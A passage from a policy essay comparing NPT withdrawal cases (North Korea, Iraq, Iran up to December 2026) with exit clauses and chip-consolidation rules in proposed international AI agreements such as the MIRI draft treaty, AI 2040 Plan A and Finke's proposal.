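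The argument is weaker for the years after 2002, and Peh and Park end their study with the withdrawal. The 31 to 0 vote in February 2003 shows that the inspectors' evidence had persuaded nearly everyone, but states still disagreed about what to do. The Council finally acted because of a nuclear test, which seismic stations could detect without inspectors. The earlier findings shaped what it demanded in Resolution 1718 but had little effect on when it acted. Peh and Park say their reasoning applies best where an inspecting body is formally linked to one that can use coercion. North Korea's case had that link, but the Council responded to the referral by sending the matter to a group of experts.

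A third group of writers blames the collapse of the 1994 Agreed Framework. The Foreign Policy In Focus analysis called this the watershed, because North Korea's plutonium was mostly contained until 2002, and afterwards the country had so much more that restoring the old terms would not have been enough. Brookings (2007) quoted a paper by Li Gun, a senior North Korean diplomat, who saw a glimmer of hope under Clinton and accused Bush of ending it by breaking off two-way dialogue. IEER's *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty* said the United States itself violated the framework in December 2001, when it named North Korea as a possible nuclear target.

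The timing supports this view. North Korea left the rods untouched for eight years while it received oil, and announced the end of the freeze 28 days after KEDO suspended the shipments. But the signs of secret enrichment predate the suspension, so North Korea was probably hedging while it received the benefits. The deal also made hedging easier because, as Peh and Park point out, it restricted inspectors to the frozen plants and gave them no authority to look for enrichment elsewhere.

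### Whether pressure or a kept bargain would have changed the outcome

Outside pressure had to work before mid-January 2003 to keep the plutonium in the rods. The three-day oil cut came two months too late. North Korea agreed to talk soon afterward, but there is no sign that the reprocessing slowed. By April, the invasion of Iraq had given North Korea another reason to continue. Its foreign ministry said that Iraq had accepted disarmament by inspection and been attacked anyway, and that only a powerful deterrent could prevent a war.

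A threat made in advance would have been more likely to work. If China had told North Korea in November 2002 that the oil would stop the day anyone touched the seals, North Korea would have had to weigh a certain and immediate loss. It is unclear whether that would have deterred a government that believed its survival was at stake, and Jiang's reply to Bush the month before suggests that China would not have made the threat.

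Washington could have kept its side of the bargain. Had the oil shipments continued, North Korea would plausibly have left the rods in the pond for a while longer, since it had shown no interest in reprocessing them while the deal lasted. But another crisis was already foreseeable. The first key reactor parts were due in mid-2005, and before delivery North Korea had to satisfy inspectors about its past nuclear activities, which it refused even to discuss. Keeping the bargain might therefore have delayed reprocessing by two or three years, or longer if the two sides had renegotiated the schedule, and would probably have delayed the first nuclear test beyond 2006. It would have done much less to limit uranium enrichment, which inspectors could not reach under the deal and which now probably supplies the material for most of North Korea's warheads.

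## 2005 to 2026: attempts to make leaving harder, and the cases of Iraq and Iran

North Korea kept its reactor, reprocessing plant and spent fuel when it left the NPT, and the remaining members had no agreed plan for the next state that tried this. At their meetings in 2004 and 2005, several governments proposed ways to make leaving harder, but few wanted to take away the right to leave. The American delegate, Sally Horn, told the 2005 review conference that withdrawal remained a sovereign right. Bunn and Timerbaev thought this conceded too much, because the United States had treated the right as conditional when it negotiated the treaty.

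### Liability for earlier violations

Cirincione (2005), in *No Easy Out*, summarised and endorsed the American proposals. Under the first, a state that broke the treaty and then left would remain responsible for the breach. France and Japan took the same position. International law probably required this already, but an agreed statement would have warned other governments and given the Security Council a basis for penalties.

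For North Korea, the liability would have covered the plutonium it hid before 1992 and the seals it cut in December 2002, when it still considered itself a member, but it would not have removed the fuel from Yongbyon.

Germany went further and proposed that a state in breach should not be able to leave. Under that rule, North Korea would still be a member and have to admit inspectors, but it already had that duty when it expelled them.

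### Inspections that outlast membership

Some IAEA safeguards agreements lapse when a state leaves the NPT, but an older kind, which covers particular plants and materials, does not depend on membership. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department when North Korea withdrew, argued in 2020 that enrichment and reprocessing plants should come under "irreversible" agreements of this older kind. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, suggested that states sign them in advance, to take effect automatically upon withdrawal.

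In 2005, the European Union proposed two rules for states that leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first would keep everything the state had developed for peaceful purposes under safeguards, including what it had built itself. The second would bar the state from using anything it had acquired from abroad, which would be frozen and then dismantled or returned to the supplier.

The second rule would have done little about North Korea because, as Bunn and Rhinelander pointed out, its reactor and fuel were largely home-made. The first rule would have covered the reactor, the reprocessing plant and all the spent fuel, but it still relied on North Korea to let inspectors in.

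The United States also wanted exporting countries to include a right of return in their supply contracts. It cited a precedent in the IAEA's statute, which lets the agency take back material supplied for one of its projects if the recipient breaks its safeguards agreement and does not correct the breach. Ford added that suppliers should treat a buyer's refusal of such a clause as a sign that the buyer might want weapons.

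A government that could keep inspectors out could also refuse to return a supplier's equipment. The supplier could still stop future deliveries, and under the American proposals even a notice of withdrawal was sufficient grounds for doing so. That threat would matter to a country that imports its reactor fuel, but North Korea made its own.

### Getting around the veto

Several proposals would have made the Security Council respond to every withdrawal. ElBaradei suggested that a notice of withdrawal trigger an automatic review. A panel of former leaders and ministers appointed by the UN secretary-general wanted the notice to prompt an immediate check on whether the state had complied with the treaty. These ideas would have made use of the three-month notice period, but a permanent member could still have blocked any action that followed.

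To deal with the veto, Goldschmidt proposed that the Security Council adopt a binding resolution before any case arose. The resolution would apply to any state and declare that a notice of withdrawal was a threat to international peace. It would give inspectors wider powers in states that had broken their safeguards agreements, keep sensitive plants under inspection, and bar withdrawing states from making weapons with material that had been under safeguards. In a narrower version, a notice would count as a threat only if the IAEA had already found the state in violation.

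China would then have had to take a position on withdrawal in general, without knowing whether the next state to leave would be a neighbour it wanted to protect. The inspection duties would have applied without another vote, though sanctions or military action would still have needed one.

### What the Council adopted

The 2005 conference ended without any substantive agreement, so none of the proposals passed. In September 2009 the Council adopted weaker versions of several in Resolution 1887. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. It encouraged exporters to secure a right to have their goods returned, and urged them to require that safeguards on those goods continue.

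Ford said the resolution was non-binding and was the only action anyone had taken on these proposals. The resolution left out the EU's rule about plants a state had built itself, the part that would have applied to Yongbyon.

### Why states wanted to keep the exit

Ford, who was the US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation until January 2021, put much of the blame on Iran, Russia and China. Iran had used the threat of withdrawal as a bargaining tool. In Ford's view, Russia and China tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. China's conduct over North Korea is consistent with this. But Russia told the 2005 conference that states should bear more responsibility for deciding to leave, provided nobody revised the treaty.

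The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, objected that making withdrawal harder would be unfair. Its members had given up nuclear weapons while five countries kept theirs, and many thought those five had not disarmed as promised. The change would have placed further limits on the countries without weapons but no new obligations on the five. Supporters of reform replied that they wanted to penalise only states that had broken the treaty, but this did not persuade the group.

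Ford thought the Non-Aligned Movement misread the treaty, but accepted that it would be unfair to change the terms after countries had joined. Ford also thought withdrawal could sometimes be justified, for example if American protection collapsed and Poland or South Korea faced invasion by a nuclear power.

In *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Joyner argued that states are legally free to leave the treaty. Like Kirgis, Joyner held that the withdrawing state judges its own reasons, and added that other governments and the Council can criticise those reasons but not overrule them. Joyner's best evidence is the United States' withdrawal in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, an agreement with Moscow that had a similar withdrawal clause. President Bush cited changes in the world rather than a particular event, and no government disputed the United States'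 right to leave.

Bunn and Timerbaev had already noted in 2005 that the missile treaty, unlike the NPT, had only two parties and did not require notice to the Security Council. This difference explains why the Council has a role when a state leaves the NPT, but it does not show that NPT members agreed to let others judge their reasons for leaving.

Ford expected no agreement at the UN, so the alternative was for willing governments to act together by passing laws that would automatically impose sanctions on any country that violated the treaty and then withdrew. They would announce this in advance. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto such laws, but they would work only against a country that needed to trade with those governments, and North Korea got most of its oil from China.

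The dispute over North Korea's status continued at the eleventh NPT review conference, held in New York in spring 2026. According to CP24's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, the country's UN envoy, Kim Song, accused the United States and its followers of groundlessly questioning that status. Kim said that North Korea had written its position as a nuclear power into its constitution and that outside pressure would not change it. A review conference could not have rewritten the treaty's withdrawal clause, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five recognised nuclear powers.

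### Iraq's plan to use the fuel between inspections

Most of these reforms would take effect only when a state announced that it was leaving. Iraq planned to make a bomb from safeguarded material while it was still in the treaty. In August 1990, soon after invading Kuwait, its government ordered a crash programme to build one weapon by April 1991. The uranium would come from research reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had directed the programme, fled to Jordan.

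Iraq had about 14 kg of unused Soviet-supplied uranium enriched to 80% and about 12 kg of lightly used French-supplied uranium enriched to 93%. Together they contained about 22 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. That is slightly less than the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. Iraq also had more heavily used Soviet fuel that it could process later.

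The plan depended on the inspection schedule. Inspectors visited about every six months, and in November 1990 they found all the fuel in place. The next visit would have been around May 1991, after the bomb was due. Monthly checks, in line with the detection goal in the IAEA's 2001 glossary, would have made such a plan much harder to hide.

Iraqi engineers had to dissolve the fuel, extract the uranium, enrich the Soviet portion further in 50 centrifuges, and turn the uranium into metal. By January 1991 they had installed extraction equipment at Tuwaitha but had not processed any fuel. The centrifuges and the bomb design were not ready either, so Iraq would almost certainly have missed its deadline. Then the American-led coalition bombed Tuwaitha and ended the project.

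The fuel survived the bombing. After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons-usable material. Inspectors accounted for the fuel and sent the last of it to Russia by February 1994. Israel had destroyed the larger of two French-built reactors at Tuwaitha in 1981, but that attack also missed the fuel. Iraq kept the French uranium and included it in its 1990 plan.

No change to the withdrawal rules would have affected this plan. More frequent inspections might have exposed it, and Iraq could not have attempted it if its suppliers had taken back the unused fuel.

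### Iran and the one-year target

In 2015 the United States, five other powers and Iran agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear program meant to guarantee a certain amount of warning. American officials defined breakout time as how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. They put breakout time before the agreement at two to three months. The limits were meant to keep it at a year or more for about ten years, so that inspectors would have time to detect an attempt and governments would have time to respond.

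The time depends on how many centrifuges Iran has, how well they work, and how far it has already enriched its uranium. The agreement allowed Iran to use 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suited to power reactors. Iran could keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, which contains about 203 kg of uranium.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. One of Iran's old centrifuges delivers roughly 0.8 to 1 unit a year. The table gives a rough calculation, assuming that Iran would use its permitted stock first and then natural uranium, and would leave 0.3% uranium-235 in the final waste.

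| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Uranium needed for one significant quantity | 27.8 kg at 90% enrichment |
| Amount Iran could make from its permitted stock | 6.7 kg, for about 350 units of work |
| Remainder, made from natural uranium | 21.1 kg, for about 4,060 units |
| Total work | About 4,400 units |
| Annual output of 5,060 centrifuges | About 4,050 to 5,060 units |
| Time needed | About 10 to 13 months |

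The one-year estimate covers only the uranium. Building a weapon would have taken longer, so the estimate was cautious in that respect. But it leaves out any centrifuges Iran might reinstall. Iran had removed about 13,000 and stored them in the country under IAEA monitoring. If it had expelled the inspectors, it could have begun putting them back.

In December 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. If it had then abandoned its agreement, it would have had to do most of the enrichment again. North Korea, by contrast, had kept all its spent fuel during its freeze, so it had material for several bombs when its deal collapsed.

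### How Iran's breakout time shrank

The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra inspections it had accepted under the agreement. The IAEA's cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the footage. In June 2022, after the agency's Board criticised Iran for not cooperating, Iran removed 27 cameras and other monitoring equipment.

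Iran removed this monitoring in stages and stayed in the NPT. Inspectors could still visit its declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, but they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. The start of a breakout was therefore harder to identify than in North Korea, where staff cut nearly all the important seals within four days.

Iran also enriched uranium to much higher levels. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, according to EU (2026). This contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

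Most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60%. If Iran left the waste at 20%, it could make one significant quantity of 90% uranium from about 49 kg of this stock with about 60 units of work. That is less than 2% of the work in the table. About 170 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could do it in about five months, and its newer models are several times faster.

### The strikes and the missing uranium

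On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Iran told the agency the same day that it had another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined.

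*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating. Iran has never said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. In March 2026 Grossi said the agency believed that a significant amount of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where the newly declared plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material.

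In late June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, according to IAEA (2025), but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones.

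UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through a procedure designed so that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. Under the 2015 agreement, any participating power could complain that Iran was in serious breach. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure, and six earlier resolutions came back into force over Russian and Chinese objections. Goldschmidt's plan for withdrawals would similarly have had the Council commit itself before a crisis. The return of sanctions on Iran did not reopen the bombed sites to inspectors.

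A second war began on 28 February 2026 and included further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The IAEA had to stop all inspections in Iran that month. It carried out one inspection in early June, at the Bushehr power plant, according to IAEA (2026). Later that month the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran then refused access throughout the summer.

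### Where things stood in December 2026

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. In *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Arms Control Association judged that the Council was unlikely to act, since Russia and China can veto any measure and had jointly condemned the referral. No Board member voted against North Korea's referral in 2003, yet the Council took more than three years to impose sanctions.

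In the following quarter, inspectors visited only one place in Iran, Bushehr. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the bombed sites. In early December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that the Leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

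Iran says the attacks caused the impasse. It argues that inspection findings could reach the United States, which sits on the Board, and help it choose targets, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports. North Korea had also accused inspectors of spying for Washington, but Iran can point to actual air strikes. The strikes do not release Iran from its safeguards agreement. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic settlement, so the government is also using access as a bargaining tool.

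Iran has not left the NPT, though some members of parliament want it to. In September one submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) also quotes Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, who said that Iran would stay in on instructions from more senior officials. He thought it should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, because announcing a withdrawal earlier would do it extra harm. In November another senior member called withdrawal a serious national demand, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

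Ardestani's view exposes a weakness in the proposals for automatic penalties. If a notice of withdrawal triggers the penalties, a government that wants a bomb has a reason to stay in the treaty until it has one. Penalties for refusing inspections would be harder to avoid by staying in the treaty, but other governments would have to agree that the refusal had gone on too long.

### What the attacks on Iran changed

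The strikes of June 2025 greatly reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had several enrichment plants and could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. Eighteen months after the strikes, it had not announced or tested a weapon. The strikes may have helped prevent one, although nobody outside the government knows whether Iran had decided to build one.

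The attacks left the fate of Iran's uranium unknown. The IAEA's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg. By September 2026 the agency could no longer establish how much there was, what form it was in or where it was. A second round of attacks did not resolve this either. If Iran can still reach the material, it needs only a small hidden plant to finish enriching it, and inspectors have not been able to check whether it has one. American planners faced a similar problem in 2003, when they could not be sure that bombing Yongbyon would destroy North Korea's plutonium.

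In Iraq, bombing stopped the crash programme, but inspectors removed the fuel. They could do so because Iraq had lost a war and accepted the Security Council's terms. Iran has not accepted such terms, and the attacks gave it a new reason to keep inspectors away from the uranium they most need to find.

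## 2023 to 2026: proposals to gather AI chips under inspection, and their exit clauses

Iraq, Iran and North Korea all kept bomb material on their own territory while inspectors watched it. Recent proposals for limiting AI would treat chips in much the same way, and they openly draw on nuclear safeguards. They differ on how much notice a state should give before withdrawing and on whether it may keep its chips.

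### From nuclear inspections to chip inspections

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cited Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification in arguing that states may be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably check. It was still unclear what the rules would be. States might slow the AI race directly, or they might assign certain kinds of advanced AI work to a joint international project and ban it everywhere else.

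*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compared two ways of tracking chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Alternatively, the chips could carry mechanisms that report their location remotely. Governments could start the visits immediately, but inspectors would need physical access. That access would depend on the host's consent, as the IAEA's did at Yongbyon.

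Chips are in one respect harder to monitor than spent fuel, because a data centre operator can misuse them without moving them, whereas North Korea had to take its rods out of the pond. Inspectors would therefore have to check how operators were using declared chips, as well as look for undeclared ones.

### Which chips the MIRI draft covers

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty with notes on each article. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve any run above 10²² FLOP. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that runs the inspections, and either country could veto that body's decisions.

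Article V, on chip consolidation, would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or exchange data faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in the same building. A separate limit on total memory makes it harder to get around the rule with slower chips.

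The limit is meant to make forbidden training impractical on unmonitored chips. Running at half their top speed, and using a faster number format than the earlier five-year estimate did, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Few individuals own that many chips. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect that clusters below 100 could be quite difficult to find.

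Each state would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find its clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment connecting them. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, so an operator could not declare chips broken and keep them.

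Under consolidation, a large data centre could stay where it is, in private hands, as long as it accepted monitoring. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Most chips would not have to move, so most American chips would remain in the United States and most Chinese chips in China.

Inside the facilities, the technical body could use resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use, and could rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. If it could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The body could also require slow network connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference, so a host that seized the chips would have to rewire them before using them for large training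 runs.

The draft is weaker on undeclared sites. A state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council approved the inspection by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts alongside the official inspections.

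### The MIRI draft's exit clause

The agreement has no end date, and Article XV repeats the NPT's "extraordinary events" test for leaving. But a departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, help the other parties ensure that it cannot build forbidden AI after it leaves. Under supervision, it must either transfer all its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a Council-approved holder outside its territory or make them permanently unusable.

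The one-year notice period has a precedent in the Outer Space Treaty, but Scher and colleagues found none for the duty to give up the chips. In 2005 the European Union proposed a similar duty for nuclear equipment that a departing state had bought abroad, but Article XV also covers what the state made itself. A comparable rule in the NPT would have required North Korea to give up its reactor, its reprocessing plant and the 8,000 rods.

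Scher and colleagues accept that the rule would be hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the NPT to continue its nuclear programme even though this brought UN sanctions. Their draft therefore leaves a state that has withdrawn open to sabotage or attack if it pursues forbidden AI. They also mention hardware locks as an option for governments that want more protection. As a precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn, they cite Resolution 1718 of October 2006, but it only imposed sanctions on North Korea, so it is a weak precedent for the use of force.

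The clause also sets no deadlines within the 12 months. A government could give notice, keep its chips running under inspection for most of the year and say it would ship them at the end. If the treaty required it to ship a fixed share of them each month, others would learn much sooner whether it meant to comply.

If the United States or China gave notice of withdrawal, it could reject every proposed destination for its chips, because the Council decides by consensus and nothing in Article XV suspends a departing member's seat. The country would still have a duty to destroy the chips, but if it refused, it could also block any penalty.

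### Plan A's inspected data centres

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario that the group presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo said the delay would give society more time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

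At the start of the scenario in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Training later resumes under shared limits.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two governments would control AI chips. They would station auditors at the few companies and factories that design and make the chips, and allow sales only to licensed customers. They would look for existing chips using sales records and the huge power demand of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of them. The governments would then move the chips into licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where each side could audit the other.

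The monitoring is meant to let the chips run finished models but not train new ones. Technicians would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips and limit the speed of the remaining connections. Equipment at the whitesite would record the data going in and out, and a separate set of computers would rerun a sample of the work to check it. Astral Codex Ten says the technology could be ready in one to two years.

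Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan relies too heavily on this technology. By the project's own assessment, many of the essential systems do not exist yet, and some core work has not started or is behind schedule. Friedman also disputes the claim that the deal needs no trust, because each side would have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. Friedman further argues that even perfect monitoring would not give either government a reason to stay in the deal as its leaders and relative power changed.

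### What Plan A assumes about defection

The plan assumes that both governments will cheat if they can. In the worst case, one of them hides the 1.5% of chips that the search misses and uses them to train dangerous military AI. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The plan therefore aims to achieve the agreement's goals within that time.

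The plan also anticipates that the agreement might collapse. Astral Codex Ten calls this the biggest risk of moving too slowly, citing the American-Russian arms treaties, which held for decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the Iran deal, which lasted barely two years. For the same reason, a permanent pause is not the plan's first choice. According to hardlyworking1's summary, the group thinks such a pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the race might then resume in worse political conditions.

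The ten-year estimate applies to secret cheating with hidden chips, so it offers little reassurance about a breakout. If a government openly took over its whitesites, it would also have the other 98.5% of its chips. If all the chips were equally fast, those would have about 66 times the computing power of the hidden ones. The risk would also grow during the agreement, because the plan has companies train steadily more capable models at these sites from the early 2030s. By the mid-2030s, a government that seized a whitesite could get AI as capable as top human experts along with the chips.

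The plan also leaves unclear how the two governments would settle a dispute before it reached that point. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan describes only half a deal, because it explains in great detail how to make computing visible but includes no procedures for making decisions. In North Korea's case, the lack of such procedures delayed governments by months.

### Finke's four-month notice period

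Finke (2026) examined how an agreement of this kind should end, and how a single state might leave it early, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a workshop in Seoul in July 2026. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train any one model, while some less capable states remain outside the agreement. No signatory can switch off another's chips, so a state's main reason to comply is to protect its reputation.

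Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a signatory has a good reason to leave. A country outside the agreement that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Once the data centre is finished, the country will be roughly level with the leading signatories. Those signatories may want to train larger models to stay ahead, so they need to be free of the cap before the data centre is ready.

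Finke then estimates how long the outsider would take to build a large enough data centre, assuming that a training run at the cap needs about as much computing power as a single American data centre contributes to one of today's largest training runs. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt frontier data centre is 12 months, but the fastest construction of any frontier facility so far took about four. Finke uses the shorter time and recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites.

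The result depends on how fast companies can build, and Finke notes that construction could speed up. It also assumes that signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's expansion. If signatories monitored chips worldwide, they would know about the data centre in advance and could accept a longer notice period.

Finke proposes a four-month wait before withdrawal so that a signatory can leave in time to respond to a rival. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets twelve months so that the remaining members have time to make the departing state harmless. In Finke's scenario, a signatory bound by MIRI's clause would have to wait eight months after the rival finished its data centre, and would have no large clusters left by then. Under the MIRI draft, members would deal with such rivals by denying chips to countries outside the agreement, and would use force if that failed.

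The table compares both proposals with the NPT.

| Agreement | Notice | What happens to the material or chips | Main purpose of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | The state keeps them | Gives the Security Council time to respond |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | The state keeps them, since it leaves in order to train larger models | Lets a signatory respond to a rival outside the agreement |
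| MIRI draft | 12 months | The state sends them abroad or makes them unusable | Gives others time to make sure the state cannot build forbidden AI |

The IAEA bases its inspection goals on how quickly a state could misuse what it already has, but none of these periods comes from such an estimate. Finke's figure measures how long a rival takes to build a data centre, which a host state that turned against the agreement would already have.

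### Why a state might ignore the exit clause

A longer notice period helps only if the state waits for it to end before acting. North Korea cut the seals on its spent fuel 19 days before it announced its withdrawal. If the NPT had required 12 months' notice, the withdrawal would have taken effect in January 2004, more than six months after North Korea said it had finished separating the plutonium.

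The duty to surrender chips has the same weakness, because a government prepared to expel inspectors from its data centres is unlikely to hand over the chips. Finke leaves open what the other members should do when they consider a withdrawal illegitimate. Finke also writes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal, but in fact NPT members have never settled the question.

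The duty would still be useful in some cases. A government that left because its priorities had changed might still want good relations with the other members, which would give it a reason to follow the procedure. The rule would also avoid the kind of dispute that followed North Korea's withdrawal, because a state that left with its large clusters would be in breach whatever its reasons.

But a strict exit clause can encourage states to break the agreement. Finke argues that a signatory is more likely to violate a treaty that restricts its freedom too much, and that states value a plausible way out because their views on AI may change quickly. Leaving under Article XV would require the United States or China to give up nearly all its capacity to develop and run advanced AI, which either seems unlikely to do voluntarily. A government that wanted to leave might instead remain a member and obstruct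 inspectors, as Iran has done, or seize the chips without giving notice.

### Does consolidation make breakout harder?

Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips in a few known places makes them easier to watch and disable. A government has less reason to seize chips if it expects to lose them soon afterwards. Scher and colleagues also think others could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby.

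*an international ai slowdown is ready whenever politicians*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this argument further. It argues that refusing to admit inspectors to a data centre would itself justify sabotage, so other states would not need to find out what the data centre was doing. The post draws a comparison with uranium enrichment plants, which it says are very hard to hide. It says states that refuse to have these plants inspected face growing pressure, up to the plants' destruction.

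The nuclear record supports only part of this argument. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, but the IAEA still does not know exactly where Iran's newest declared plant is. North Korea expelled its inspectors twice and nobody attacked it. The argument is stronger for very large data centres, which are hard to hide because they are so big and use so much power. A state could move its chips, as some Americans feared in 2003 that North Korea was doing with its fuel rods, but to train a large model it would have to gather many of them again somewhere with enough power.

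The objection to consolidation is that it leaves the host with a large stock of working chips to seize. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments instead dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout. They kept the chips because they wanted people to be able to go on using existing AI and thought a less burdensome agreement had a better chance politically. They are confident that governments can track chips and verify their use, so they doubt that a longer breakout time justifies shutting the chips down. But tracking mainly helps against secret cheating. Once a state has openly seized its chips, other governments already know where they were and who has them, and the remaining protection is what those governments are willing to do about it.

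Even without an agreement, the United States and China would have most of these chips in the same large data centres, with no foreign inspectors there. For those two countries, consolidation therefore adds a warning, though it gives less protection than removing or destroying the chips.

These proposals could increase the danger from other countries. Under Plan A, those countries would accept the rules in return for benefits, including data centres on their own territory. Under the MIRI draft, access to chips is also a reason to join, and sales between members would normally be approved. A country with few chips could therefore join, acquire a large cluster legally and later expel the inspectors.

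The MIRI draft partly addresses this. It is stricter about sales of chip-making equipment than about sales of chips, and the Council would have to consider the risk that the buyer might withdraw before approving an equipment sale. Scher and colleagues worry less about chips because these typically last only a few years, whereas a factory could keep supplying a state long after it left. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to stop members from building up stocks that would shorten a breakout. A commenter on the newsletter of the research group Forethought similarly asked whether chip production should slow down because nobody knows how fast a defector could gain a decisive advantage.

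## What a host state could do with seized chips, and how quickly

A government that seized an inspected data centre would already have working chips. Suppose a state hosts 100,000 H100-equivalents at one declared site, under an agreement that lets it run existing AI models but not train large new ones, and it orders the inspectors out. Before starting a large training run, it would have to disconnect the monitoring equipment, remove any limits on the chips' network and power, and assemble staff, software and data. No state has done this, so the time it would take can only be estimated from calculation and experience with ordinary data centres.

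### From expulsion to the start of training

North Korea cut the first seal ten days before the last inspector left, and its plutonium was still inside the fuel rods when the inspectors were gone. Chips could keep running throughout an expulsion, and they need no chemical processing. In that respect they are closer to plutonium metal than to spent fuel. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months with spent fuel.

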